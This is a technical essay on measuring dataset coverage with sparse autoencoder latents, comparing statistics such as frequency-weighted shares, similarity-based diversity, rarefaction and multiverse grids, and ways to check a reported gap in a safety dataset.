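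Peng and colleagues explain the pattern with a theory that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features. A dictionary of limited size tends to recover the features most common in its training texts, so two SAEs share the features that are common in both sets of texts. The results fit this theory, since latents common in both sets matched more often.

Song and colleagues found that, in synthetic data, the number of latents for a topic grew roughly as its frequency to the power 1.34, so a topic ten times as common as another received about 22 times as many latents. An SAE trained on user queries may therefore have dozens of latents for illegal requests, while one trained on web pages has a few. A safety dataset could then appear to have many small gaps when measured with the first SAE, but only one or two broad gaps when measured with the second.

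### Gaps found with another model's dictionary

Bohacek and colleagues repeated their benchmark analysis with an SAE for Gemma 2 2B instead of the one for Llama 3.1 8B. The scores were distributed similarly for both dictionaries, with a few concepts covered heavily and many covered weakly. The poorly covered concepts fell under similar broad themes, but the individual concepts differed. The similar distribution is weak evidence of agreement, because two dictionaries could have equally many poorly covered concepts without sharing any.

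The comparison also can't show why the concepts differ, because the language model, the layer, the dictionary width and the SAE's training all change at once. The Llama layer is 19 of 32, and the Gemma layer is 20 of 26, which is nearer to the output. The other check, which removes a random 20% of each benchmark, keeps the dictionary fixed and so measures only sampling noise.

Li and colleagues used one model's missing latents to write training texts for another. When they trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct, latents from Llama raised the toxicity score by 1.60 to 5.13 points more than Qwen's own latents did, whichever of three models wrote the texts. When they trained Llama, latents from Mistral worked best. They conclude that the three models share a feature space.

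The results show that a list of gaps can be useful outside the model it came from. The models may still have different gaps, since different lists of harmful requests could all make good training data. If the lists had been nearly identical, switching between them should have made little difference to the scores.

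## Is any coverage statistic stable across these choices?

No published measurement has shown a coverage statistic to be stable across all these choices. Several alternatives to the plain share of latents hardly change when latents split, but most of them give rare concepts very little weight or add a new threshold. The more promising options group similar latents or compare datasets of equal size, but no coverage study has used either.

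Two tests help compare coverage statistics. The splitting test replaces one latent with several that divide up the same cases, and the statistic should hardly change. The removal test removes a concept from the data, and the statistic should fall. The splitting test means little on its own, because a statistic that always equals 100% would pass it.

The plain share is not stable. In the earlier example with 100 latents and 500 texts, splitting the ten rarer latents lowers coverage from 99.9% to 68.1%. Removing one of the ten rarer concepts lowers it by only 1.0 point with the narrow dictionary and 2.1 points with the wide one. Ideally, losing one concept in a hundred would lower coverage by about 1 point with either dictionary, and splitting would not change it.

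### Weighting latents by frequency

One option is to count each latent in proportion to how often it activates:

$$C_w = \frac{\sum_i p_i\, c_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

$p_i$ is the share of texts in the source that activate latent $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the dataset activates that latent and 0 otherwise. In practice, the values of $p_i$ would come from the anchor data.

In the example, splitting lowers this figure only from 99.99% to 98.7%. The ten rarer latents hold 2.2% of the total weight, and so do the hundred latents that replace them, so splitting them can't lower the figure by more than 2.2 points. But this result depends on the common latents not splitting. If each of the 90 common latents also split into 50 equal parts, every latent would activate on one text in a thousand, and both the weighted figure and the plain share would be 39.4%.

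The weighted figure fails the removal test because few readers would notice the change when a rarer concept is removed. The figure drops by 0.2 points with the narrow dictionary and 0.1 points with the wide one.

This weakness is hard to avoid. If a latent's weight must equal the total weight of its parts for any number of parts, weight has to be proportional to frequency. A rare concept then gets almost no weight. Weighting by the square root of frequency is a compromise. Under this weighting, splitting lowers coverage from 99.97% to 91.8%, and removing a concept lowers it by about half a percentage point with either dictionary.

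Frequency-weighted coverage can be estimated with a method from species sampling. *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (Good, 1953) estimates the chance that the next animal caught belongs to an unseen species by dividing the number of species seen exactly once by the number of animals caught. The method can be applied to latents by treating each latent as a species and each activation of a latent by a text as an animal caught. With the wide dictionary, 500 texts produce about 2,300 such activations, and about 30 latents activate in exactly one text. The estimated chance that the next activation comes from an unseen latent is therefore 1.3%, which matches the weighted coverage of 98.7%.

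Good's estimate needs no anchor data, but it describes only the source of the sample. If that source lacks a concept, the concept's latents never appear in the sample, and the estimate can't account for them. In the example, removing a rarer concept from the source raises the wide dictionary's estimated coverage from 98.7% to 98.8%. The estimate also assumes random sampling, so it doesn't suit texts written to activate particular latents.

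### Three versions of FAC

Li and colleagues compared three versions of FAC for toxicity detection and got similar figures: 81.78% for the binary version, 79.44% with latents weighted by their frequency in the generated texts, and 83.65% with latents weighted by strength. Weighting may therefore have little effect.

However, the three figures may be based on plain counts from three different datasets. They correspond to 175, 170 and 179 of the 214 missing latents. Only about 2% of percentages with two decimal places match a whole count out of 214, so it would be surprising if two weighted averages both did. The models trained with each version also had different scores, which suggests that each version produced its own texts.

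The description of the weights is also puzzling. A latent that no generated text activates has a frequency of zero in those texts, so using these frequencies as weights in both the numerator and denominator would make coverage 100% by definition.

Even if the figures do describe one dataset, agreement at one width and one cutoff is weak evidence of agreement at other settings. In the example, the plain and frequency-weighted figures differ by less than 0.1 points with the narrow dictionary but by more than 30 with the wide one. The toxicity dataset also has only 200 texts for 214 missing latents, so the latents' frequencies are probably more even than in ordinary data, which would reduce the effect of weighting.

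### Grouping latents that share a concept

An analyst who knows which latents belong together can count a group as covered when any of its members activates. This method passes both tests if the groups are correct. In the example, correct groups restore the wide dictionary's coverage to 99.9%, and removing a concept lowers coverage by 1.0 point, as it does with the narrow dictionary.

If the groups are incomplete, much of the problem returns. For example, if the analyst joins five of the ten parts of each rarer concept and leaves the other five separate, coverage is 79.2%. Groups that are too broad cause the opposite error. A group for dog breeds, for example, still counts as covered when no texts about labradors remain.

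Leask and colleagues built groups of this kind when they exchanged latents between SAEs of different widths. They linked a latent in the wider SAE to a latent in the narrower one if the cosine similarity between their directions exceeded the threshold they also used to identify novel latents. Latents connected by any chain of links formed one group.

A small change in the threshold can change the groups completely. In the earlier case of three colours and three shapes, if the six directions are perpendicular and equally long, the direction for "blue square" has a cosine of 0.707 with both "blue" and "square". At the GPT-2 threshold of 0.7, all six latents in the narrow dictionary and all nine in the wide one form a single group, so one text about a blue square covers everything. At 0.71, no latents are linked.

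Grouping latents that activate together also requires a threshold, and it can join unrelated concepts, as with the time and political latents. The Tree SAE that Cao and colleagues propose instead assigns parents during training. A child's activation is set to zero unless its parent is active, so any text that covers a child also covers its parent. An analyst could report coverage separately for each level of the tree, but the number of levels and of latents in each would be further choices. Nobody has reported coverage for such a tree.

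### Giving similar latents partial credit

Ecologists face the splitting problem whenever they reclassify a species as two. The species count rises although no animal has changed. Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*, addressed this by including the similarity between species. Reeve, Leinster and colleagues (2014), in *How to partition diversity*, give the measure in a form equivalent to

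$${}^{q}D^{Z}(p) = \left(\sum_i p_i\,(Zp)_i^{\,q-1}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-q}}, \qquad (Zp)_i = \sum_j Z_{ij}\,p_j$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of individuals in species $i$, and $Z_{ij}$ is the similarity between species $i$ and $j$, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. $(Zp)_i$ is the total abundance of species similar to $i$, including $i$ itself, with each weighted by its similarity to $i$. The order $q$ controls how much rare species count, and they count most at $q = 0$. The result is an effective number of distinct species. At $q = 1$ the formula is undefined, so its limit is used instead.

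Suppose a species with a share of 0.6 splits into two identical halves of 0.3 each. The halves have a similarity of 1, so $(Zp)_i$ is still 0.6 for both. Together they add the same amount to the sum as the original species did, so the diversity doesn't change. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) proves this for every order and discusses the same split in a community whose other two species have shares of 0.1 and 0.3. At the highest order, treating the halves as unrelated doubles the diversity from 1.67 to 3.33. Giving them a similarity of 0.9 raises it only to 1.75.

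The book extends the argument to surveys at different levels of detail, such as genus, species and subspecies. If similarity is consistent across the levels, the diversities are on one scale and differ much only when the groups have real internal variation. Comparing dictionary widths requires something close to this.

A diversity measure isn't yet a coverage measure, because it has no reference dataset. Reeve and colleagues supply one with a measure they call representativeness. At $q = 0$, it is

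$$\bar{\rho} = \sum_i s_i\,\frac{(Zp)_i}{(Zs)_i}$$

where $s_i$ is latent $i$'s share of activations in the examined data and $p_i$ is its share in a larger collection that includes that data. If all latents count as unrelated, this is the same as frequency-weighted coverage. If the parts of a split latent count as identical, it is the frequency-weighted coverage of the groups, so splitting has no effect at all. But a rare concept still has little weight. At higher orders, the measure also falls when the dataset's mix differs from the collection's, which would penalise a dataset written to contain many rare behaviours.

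An alternative gives each concept equal weight, however many latents represent it:

$$C_Z = \frac{\sum_i w_i \max_{j\,\in\,\text{active}} Z_{ij}}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\sum_j Z_{ij}}$$

The sums run over all latents in the reference set, and the maximum runs over those the dataset activates. Ten identical latents each get a weight of one tenth, so their concept counts once. An inactive latent gets partial credit when a similar one is active. The denominator is the Leinster–Cobbold diversity of order 0 when all latents have equal shares, which can be read as an effective number of latents.

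The table applies this statistic to the wide dictionary, varying the similarity between the ten parts of a concept.

| Similarity between parts | Effective number of latents | Coverage of 500 texts | Fall when one rarer concept is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 99.9% | 1.0 point |
| 0.9 | 101 | 99.3% | 1.0 point |
| 0.5 | 108 | 94.8% | 1.2 points |
| 0 | 190 | 68.1% | 2.1 points |

The statistic passes both tests when the parts are very similar and gets gradually worse as they become less similar. Unlike the colour and shape groups, it doesn't jump when a similarity crosses a threshold.

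The similarities are difficult to choose. Suppose an analyst uses the cosine between two decoder directions and sets negative values to zero. For 65,536 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the average similarity would be only about 0.006, but each latent's similarities would sum to about 408 over the whole dictionary. Every latent would therefore appear to have hundreds of near-duplicates, and the effective number of latents would be about 160. To avoid this, the analyst would have to set small similarities to zero, which reintroduces a threshold.

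*Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (2015) suggests deriving similarities from a taxonomic tree when nothing more refined is available. A tree of latents could serve the same purpose, but its accuracy would depend on the parent-child links that also make grouping difficult.

### Measuring the variety of texts directly

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, measure the variety of a collection without sorting its items into species or latents. They put the similarity between every pair of items in a matrix $K$, with ones on the diagonal. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, the score is

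$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

A collection of $n$ identical texts scores 1, and one of $n$ completely dissimilar texts scores $n$. Merging identical items and adding their weights does not change the score.

If the similarities come from the language model's own activations, the score can't depend on dictionary width, sparsity or SAE training, because no SAE is involved. If they come from SAE latents, feature splitting affects the score. A text about labradors and a text about poodles may share one dog latent in a narrow dictionary, which gives a similarity of 1 and a score of 1. In a wide dictionary with separate breed latents, the similarity is 0 and the score is 2. Comparing the SAE's reconstructed activations instead would reduce this difference, because related latents tend to have similar directions.

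The Vendi score falls only slightly when a concept is removed. If we treat each activation in the example as a separate item, identical to others of the same concept and unrelated to the rest, the score for the source is 95.3 with either dictionary. Removing one of the rarer concepts lowers it to 94.7. The score would recover if texts on a new subject, such as recipes, took that concept's place. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to other orders, some of which give rare items more influence. These versions also lack a reference dataset, so neither they nor the original score can identify which concepts are missing.

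Measures of this kind also don't always rank datasets correctly. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 measures on sequences of five datasets. In one sequence the number of topics rose from 10 to 50, and others varied how evenly the texts were spread or how different the topics were. On simulated data, the Vendi score's correlation with the true order was at least 0.9 for each kind of change. On Wikipedia sentences, its correlation averaged 0.77, and no measure consistently reached 0.9. Each step in the number of topics added ten, a much larger change than the loss of one concept.

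Su and colleagues also found that changing the embedding model, which turns a sentence into a vector, could change how well a measure performed. A measure that doesn't use SAEs therefore avoids some choices but still depends on the choice of representation. For toxicity detection, Li and colleagues found only weak and inconsistent correlations between the score after training and several measures of spread in embeddings, which did not include the Vendi score.

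### Comparing datasets of equal size

Part of the fall in coverage after splitting comes from comparing a small dataset with a large anchor. Rarefaction, another method from ecology, corrects for this by calculating how many species the larger sample would contain if it were cut to the size of the smaller one. If $N_i$ of the $N$ anchor texts activate latent $i$, the expected number of latents in a random subset of $n$ texts is

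$$E[S_n] = \sum_i \left[1 - \binom{N-N_i}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}\right]$$

The ratio inside the brackets is the chance that none of the $n$ texts activates the latent.

An analyst can divide the number of latents a dataset activates by this expected number. A random sample of 500 texts then scores about 100% with either dictionary, because it activates as many latents as 500 anchor texts would. If one rarer concept is missing, the score is 99.0% with the narrow dictionary and 97.0% with the wide one. On average, this statistic passes both tests.

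A single small dataset may still give a misleading result. With the wide dictionary, the score for 500 texts has a standard deviation of about 3.8 points, more than the 3-point fall. With 5,000 texts, the fall is 5.2 points and the standard deviation is only 0.4. The calculation assumes independent texts of similar length. If lengths differ, matching token counts would be fairer.

Rarefaction compares how many latents two datasets activate, not which ones. A dataset that activated ten other latents from the anchor instead of ten relevant ones would still score 100%.

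Chao and Jost (2012), in *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation*, argue that comparing samples of equal size can be unfair, because it takes a larger sample to reveal the same share of a more diverse community's members. They instead compare samples at equal completeness, which they estimate with a method based on Good's. This method suits comparing two datasets encoded with the same dictionary, such as a set of short commands and a broad collection of conversations.

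Matching dictionaries of different widths on completeness doesn't make their coverage comparable. In the example, 500 texts are 98.7% complete with the wide dictionary and cover 68.1% of its latents. The narrow dictionary reaches the same completeness with about 102 texts, which cover 95.9% of its latents. Matching the two at 99.99% completeness would raise plain coverage to 99.9% for the narrow dictionary and 99.7% for the wide one, but the wide one would need about 5,000 texts.

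### Counting only what reappears

Another possibility is to count only latents that reappear in every dictionary. Peng and colleagues found that about 70% of the latents in their roughly 4,000-latent SAEs had a match in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,072 latents.

Restricting coverage to latents shared between dictionaries would probably make it steadier but exclude rare concepts, since small dictionaries tend to recover only the most common features. In the example, only the 90 common latents appear in both dictionaries. Their coverage is almost 100% whether or not the rarer latents split, but it also stays the same when a rarer concept disappears.

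That objection may weaken at larger widths. Peng and colleagues also tested hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, and found the best recovery at every level in SAEs with about 65,000 or 131,000 latents. In some cases, recovery of a general concept fell as the dictionary grew and then rose again. If this holds for other concepts, a very wide dictionary might contain both general latents and their specific versions, and an analyst could count only the general ones. But these SAEs encode whole texts, so token-level SAEs may behave differently.

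Researchers can also select latents that reappear in other training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Such a dictionary might give more repeatable gaps, but it would leave out some rare latents, which reappear less often.

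Groups of unstable latents occupy similar subspaces in every run, so an analyst might measure coverage of subspaces instead. This could be, for example, the share of independent directions in the anchor data that also appear in the examined data, with each direction weighted equally. If each concept in the example had its own independent direction, shared by its parts, coverage would be 99.9% with either dictionary and would fall by 1.0 point when a concept was removed.

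Real concepts don't have independent directions. The SAE behind FAC has 65,536 latents for activations with 4,096 dimensions, or 16 latents per dimension, so the remaining latents could easily span the direction of a missing one. A dataset of 200 texts with 178 tokens each has 35,600 activations, enough to use every dimension at least slightly. Subspace coverage would then be close to 100% with or without the concept.

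Restricting the measure to the unstable subspace wouldn't help much. Gerasimov and colleagues estimated that the directions of unstable latents have an effective dimension of 59% to 65% of the whole space. In GPT-2 Small, that is about 450 to 500 of 768 dimensions, far too many to represent one concept or a few related ones.

### Reporting every cutoff

A curve of coverage at every cutoff would show how much a result depends on that choice. It could also show whether the ranking of two datasets depends on the cutoff, which is the case if their curves cross. *Entropy and Diversity* explains that rankings by diversity can depend on $q$ in the same way, because the curves for two communities over all values of $q$ may cross.

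The area under such a curve gives one number without a fixed cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is a share $\alpha$ of each latent's maximum in the anchor data, $a_i$, and $s_i$ is the latent's maximum in the examined data. Averaging coverage over all values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 gives

$$\int_0^1 C(\alpha)\,d\alpha = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \min\left(1, \frac{s_i}{a_i}\right)$$

where $M$ is the number of latents that the anchor data activates. A latent that reaches half its anchor maximum gets half credit. In the first section's toy case, the four latents get credits of 0.70, 0.26, 0 and 0, so the score is 24%.

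This avoids a fixed cutoff but still depends on dictionary width. Each latent gets at most the credit it would get from a presence count, so the wide dictionary's score in the example can't exceed 68.1%. The score also falls as the anchor grows, because larger samples tend to have higher maxima.

### Rankings and differences

Someone choosing between datasets may only need to know how they rank by coverage. The one-step and two-step texts show that this ranking can stay the same even when a different cutoff changes the coverage estimates.

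Splitting can make a ranking less reliable even when the expected order stays the same. For example, one random dataset of 500 texts might include every concept while another of the same size lacks a rarer one. If latents activate independently, the narrow dictionary ranks the complete dataset first in about 94% of such pairs, and most of the others are ties. The wide dictionary ranks the complete dataset first in only about 70% of pairs and the incomplete one first in about 25%. With 5,000 texts per dataset, the wide dictionary would almost always give the correct order.

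Measuring a dataset's coverage before and after adding texts removes much of this noise, because the original texts activate the same latents both times. The size of the change still depends on the dictionary. Texts that fully cover a missing concept raise coverage by 1.0 point with the narrow dictionary and by up to 5.3 points with the wide one. An analyst can use the change to check whether the new texts helped, but not to estimate what share of the model's concepts they added.

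### How each statistic responds to each choice

In the table, "measured" means researchers reported the coverage result under more than one setting. "Derived" means the answer follows from the definition or the example, and "untested" means neither applies. The size-matched entries assume that both datasets are random samples from one source.

| Statistic | Width | Cutoff | Dead and dense latents | Layer | Training run |
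|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain share | Derived: can fall sharply | Measured: can fall by half | Derived: depends on which ones count | Untested | Untested |
| Frequency-weighted share | Derived: steady if only rare latents split | Untested | Derived: dead ones have no weight, dense ones have the most | Untested | Untested |
| Grouped latents | Derived: steady if the groups are right | Untested | Derived: dense ones can join unrelated groups | Untested | Untested |
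| Similarity-weighted share | Derived: steady if the parts are very similar | Untested | Derived: dead ones lower it unless excluded | Untested | Untested |
| Vendi score on model activations | Derived: no effect | Derived: no effect | Derived: no effect | Untested | Derived: no effect |
| Size-matched count | Derived: about 100% without a gap | Derived: about 100% without a gap | Derived: dead ones have no effect, dense ones pull it towards 100% | Derived: about 100% without a gap | Derived: about 100% without a gap |
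| Latents found at every width | Derived: steady, but misses rare concepts | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Subspace coverage on model activations | Derived: no effect | Derived: no activation cutoff, but may need one for variance | Derived: no effect | Untested | Derived: no effect |
| Area under the cutoff curve | Derived: can fall sharply | Derived: no effect | Derived: dead ones have no effect | Untested | Untested |
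| Ranking by plain share | Derived: can reverse in small datasets | Measured: no reversals in 15 comparisons | Derived: dead ones have no effect | Untested | Untested |

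## How can a reported gap be checked?

An analyst can search the dataset for the concept without using the latent, then repeat the estimate with other SAEs and with random data. In a hypothetical example, a safety dataset has 500 short requests and the anchor has 5,000 longer conversations. An SAE with 64,000 latents has one for "requests for help forging a document", which activates on 40 anchor texts and none of the 500 requests.

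### Six checks on one missing latent

1. Search the data. Keywords such as "forge" and "fake" find three forgery requests in the dataset. A search by meaning finds a fourth, from a tenant who wants to sign a reference in the landlord's name. Ordinary text embeddings suit this search better than overlap between active latents, which would bring the SAE back in. *Beyond a Bag of Features* also found that such overlap recovered human categories no more reliably than the model's own activations did. The same search finds 100 forgery requests in the anchor, and the latent activates on only 38 of them. If the search had found nothing in the dataset, the gap would probably be real.

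2. Look at related latents. A parent latent for deceiving institutions activates on three of the four requests, and a sibling for fake sick notes activates on two. The sibling may have absorbed some of the forgery latent's cases. If only the parent were active in the dataset, the texts might concern some other kind of deception.

3. Paraphrase the texts. The analyst writes five paraphrases of each request, and 5 of the 20 activate the latent. The wording therefore explains at least part of the gap. If each original also had a one-in-four chance of activating the latent, all four would fail 32% of the time. If no paraphrase had worked, the latent might stand for something narrower than its description, such as official certificates.

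4. Train a classifier. The analyst trains a simple linear classifier on the model's activations, using forgery requests from the anchor and innocent questions about documents. It works on held-out examples and flags all four requests, so the model represents the concept even though the latent doesn't activate. If it had flagged nothing, the gap would look more real. If it had failed on the held-out examples, its results for the dataset would mean little.

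5. Repeat with a second width, seed and layer. A dictionary with 256,000 latents has one for forged signatures, which activates on one of the requests. With another random seed, the matching latent activates on two, and at a deeper layer it activates on three. The gap therefore depends on the SAE. If the latents in all these SAEs had stayed inactive, the gap would be reproducible, but the four requests would still show that the concept is present.

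6. Compare with random subsets. If the analyst draws 500 full-length anchor texts at random, the latent stays inactive in only 1.5% of draws, which makes the gap look significant. But the dataset's texts are shorter. After the analyst cuts the anchor texts to the same lengths, the latent activates on only 15 of the 5,000, and 21% of random subsets miss it. The cut texts contain 60 forgery requests, and 27% of subsets have four or fewer. The dataset is therefore not unusually short of them.

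Even the 1.5% would be weaker evidence than it seems, because the analyst picked this latent from a list of gaps. If the reference set had 300 latents this common, a random subset would miss four or five of them on average.

The checks can also disagree with each other:

| Search of the dataset | Classifier | Latents in other SAEs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds nothing | Flags nothing | Inactive | The concept is absent, perhaps by chance |
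| Finds examples | Flags them | Active | The original latent missed them |
| Finds examples | Flags them | Inactive | The SAEs share a weakness, or their latents are narrower than their descriptions |
| Finds examples | Misses them | Inactive | This layer may not represent the concept in a form that a linear classifier can detect |
| Finds nothing | Flags some texts | Active | The search was too narrow, or the other methods respond to something related |

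A classifier also works for concepts that have no latent. Bohacek and colleagues point out that their method can't detect gaps for such concepts, so checking the gaps it reports won't reveal those gaps either.

### Latents that match a concept but don't activate

The classifier can help confirm absorption. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests for SAEs, uses examples that a classifier gets right but the main latents for the concept miss. It checks whether another active latent points at least slightly in the classifier's direction and supplies at least 40% of the activation's component along that direction. If the sick-note latent passed this test on two of the forgery requests, the analyst could reasonably count those two as covered.

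When matching latents between SAEs, the analyst shouldn't rely on direction alone. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a small model with known features and matched each feature to the latent with the most similar direction, ignoring its sign. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features had a latent that never activated when the feature was present, compared with only two in a well-trained SAE.

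One cause is that a model can store two features in opposite directions. A single latent then matches both but can activate for only one of them. In a public SAE for GPT-2 Small, Bal found a match for only 7 of 83 concepts, and one of those matches failed this way. Matching latents by the texts that activate them avoids this problem.

### Varying the choices together

The fifth check is to change one choice at a time. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* similarly varies width and L0 for Gemma 3 27B and finds that its main result holds. But how much one choice matters can depend on how another is set, and changing them separately can't reveal that.

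Multiverse analysis, a method from statistics, is one way to check a reported gap. The analyst lists the defensible options for each decision and runs every combination. As *One Model Many Scores* (2023) explains, this gives a distribution of results instead of a single result. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) describes an early example, in which Steegen and colleagues reran a study of relationship status and fertility. The study's result depended heavily on the definition of "single".

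A small coverage grid might have two options for each of four choices, giving 16 combinations. The table shows invented coverage figures for the safety dataset. An asterisk means forgery counts as missing because no matching latent passes the cutoff in the dataset.

| Width and cutoff | Middle layer, seed A | Middle layer, seed B | Deeper layer, seed A | Deeper layer, seed B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
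| 64,000, cutoff 0 | 80%* | 78% | 74% | 72% |
| 64,000, median cutoff | 64%* | 62% | 58% | 56% |
| 256,000, cutoff 0 | 72% | 70% | 66% | 64% |
| 256,000, median cutoff | 40%* | 38%* | 34%* | 32%* |

Coverage ranges from 32% to 80%. Relative to the top-left cell (80%), changing the width alone lowers coverage by 8 points, the cutoff alone by 16, the layer alone by 6 and the seed alone by 2. If these effects simply added up, changing all four would give 48%, but the actual figure is 32%. The stricter cutoff lowers coverage by 32 points in the wide dictionary and by 16 in the narrow one.

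In a complete grid like this, the share of the variation due to one choice is

$$\text{share}_k = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\bar y_k)}{\operatorname{Var}(y)}$$

Here $y$ is the coverage in each of the 16 cells, and $\bar y_k$ is the average coverage under each option of choice $k$. Coverage averages 68% at one width and 52% at the other, and these two averages have a variance of 64. The variance across the whole grid is 234, so width accounts for 27% of the total variance.

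| Choice | Average coverage under each option | Share of variation | Comparisons in which the forgery gap appears or disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | 72% and 48% | 62% | 4 of 8 |
| Width | 68% and 52% | 27% | 4 of 8 |
| Layer | 63% and 57% | 4% | 2 of 8 |
| Seed | 61% and 59% | 0.4% | 2 of 8 |

The other 7% comes from the interaction between width and cutoff. All these shares depend on the options in the grid. If the two cutoffs had been 0 and 0.01, the cutoff would probably have accounted for much less.

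The last column compares pairs of cells that differ in only one choice. The seed barely affects the coverage percentage, but in a quarter of the comparisons it changes whether forgery counts as missing. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) lists this kind of direct count among the ways to measure a decision's importance. A common alternative is to fit a regression to the grid, which can be misleading if it fits poorly.

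The forgery gap appears in 6 of the 16 cells. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) argues that a result is not robust if it holds under only some of the choices. A developer with limited time could start with the gaps that appear in at least 12 cells.

A gap that appears in most cells can still be due to chance, because every SAE should miss a concept that a small sample happens to lack. The analyst can check for this by running random subsets through the same grid. *Boba* (2020), a paper on software for multiverse analysis, describes a similar comparison with results from randomly shuffled data.

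### Evidence from scores for latent descriptions

No coverage study has published a grid of this kind, but *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar for automatic descriptions of latents. One language model describes a latent from texts that activate it, and another scores how well the description predicts the latent's activations. The researchers varied the text collection, the random draw of example texts, the describing model and the description's wording, and compared three types of SAE.

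The four pipeline choices together accounted for more of the variation than the type of SAE did, for all four scoring methods and both language models. With one method on Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the type of SAE for less than 7%. The researchers didn't test every combination or vary the layer, and they describe the shares as approximate.

Much of this instability did not show in the average scores. With the method that van der Ben and colleagues found most stable, the average on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. But with this method and two others, the ten highest-scoring latents from one random draw overlapped with those from another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Coverage could similarly stay steady while the named gaps change.

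van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with new random draws and checking whether the top latents overlap at least twice as much as chance predicts. An analyst could do the same with lists of gaps. Two random lists of 60 latents from a set of 400 would share about nine, a Jaccard similarity of 8%. If the actual lists share 30, the similarity is 33%, about four times the chance level. This is a low bar, because small datasets tend to miss the same rare latents.

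### Building a grid from released SAEs

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides the most suitable public SAEs for such a grid. For each of the five sizes of Gemma 3, it includes SAEs at four layers, with four widths from about 16,000 to 1 million latents and three sparsity targets. That makes 48 SAEs per model, and testing each at three activation cutoffs gives 144 cells.

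The release has extra random seeds for only one combination of width and sparsity. An analyst can therefore compare seeds at different cutoffs, but not at different widths. The sparse autoencoders from Karvonen and colleagues cover seven types, three widths and six sparsity levels, but only one layer in each of two language models.

Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, a guide to the SAEs for one model, recommends the two middle widths, about 64,000 and 256,000, and an L0 of 30 to 60 for most purposes. A smaller grid might use these settings. For a larger grid, *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses* (2023) proposes running only a sample of the combinations and using it to estimate how sensitive the result is to each choice.

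An analyst can test extra cutoffs without any new training, but has to train more SAEs to test different seeds at each width. Li and colleagues took about 4.4 hours on four H100 processors to train one SAE. At that rate, training eight SAEs to cover two widths, two layers and two seeds would take about 35 hours.

The analyst should also record failures in each cell of the coverage grid. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), a multiverse analysis of research on political texts, found that one language model failed to classify more than half of the texts. Across the paper's tests, such failures affected some parties more than others. Similarly, an SAE could appear to have few gaps because many of its latents lack usable descriptions and never enter the reference set.

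### Does filling a gap change behaviour?

When Li and colleagues targeted more of the missing latents, performance rose at each step on every task.

| Missing latents targeted | Toxicity detection (AUPRC) | Reward modelling (accuracy) | Steering: sycophancy | Steering: survival instinct | Instruction following (win rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45.60 | 68.64 | 6.00 | 21.33 | 10.19 |
| 60% | 46.62 | 71.64 | 18.67 | 28.67 | 18.06 |
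| 100% | 49.12 | 74.76 | 40.67 | 40.00 | 21.26 |

The toxicity scores come from training only the classifier's final layer. Targeting the first 30% of the latents gave about two thirds of the total gain over the baseline of 38.97. The sycophancy result is much less certain, with a standard deviation of 28 points at 30%.

Targeting more latents usually means adding more texts, which could explain the gains. To test this, Li and colleagues kept the number of toxicity texts at 200 while varying the share of latents they targeted. The score still rose with the share, and extra texts for the same latents helped only slightly. This is good evidence that covering more concepts helps, but it doesn't show that those concepts had to be missing from the original data, since a wider range of familiar concepts might also help.

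The controls address that question more directly. In the main setting, where training also adjusts the language model itself, the toxicity scores were:

| Texts written for | Score (AUPRC) | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No added texts (baseline) | 38.97 | — |
| Clusters of raw activations | 45.57 | 6.60 |
| Random SAE latents | 50.61 | 11.64 |
| Missing latents relevant to toxicity | 62.60 | 23.63 |

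Targeting random latents gave about half of the full gain, so at least that much doesn't require finding the gaps. It may not require an SAE either, since Alpaca, an ordinary way of generating training texts, scored 50.59 with the same number of synthetic texts as the main method.

The remaining 12 points suggest that the choice of latents matters, but they don't show why. Unlike the targeted latents, the random ones came from the whole dictionary, so most were probably unrelated to toxicity and some were already covered. The main method may have done better simply because it produced more texts about toxic requests. The paper gives no standard deviation for the random control, though the 12-point difference is well above the standard deviation of 4.41 points reported for the main method.

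A better control would use texts that target latents relevant to toxicity but already covered, with the same number of texts and balance of toxic and harmless examples. Relevance would explain the gain if these texts worked as well as the texts for missing latents, but if they worked less well, filling the gaps would contribute to it.

In a second round, Li and colleagues found 113 missing latents and wrote texts that activated about 64% of them. Further training raised the toxicity score from 61.08 to 64.18. They didn't compare this with a second round of untargeted texts, so the extra training may explain some of the gain. The first round had left only 39 latents uncovered at a cutoff of 0, so training the model, or a change in the settings, must have altered which latents counted as missing.

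None of these experiments tests any gap on its own. The toxicity test has 2,853 queries, of which about 209 are toxic, and 214 latents were missing from the starting data. That is less than one toxic query per gap on average, so we can't tell from the overall score whether the model improved on any particular concept.

For the forgery latent, a developer could train one model with 20 added forgery requests and another with 20 added requests about a harmful topic that the data already covers well. The developer would then test both models on a large set of new forgery requests. If the first model did no better than the second, filling the gap had little practical value. If it did better, the added forgery requests were useful, but the reported gap could still be false, because more examples can help even when the dataset already contains the concept.
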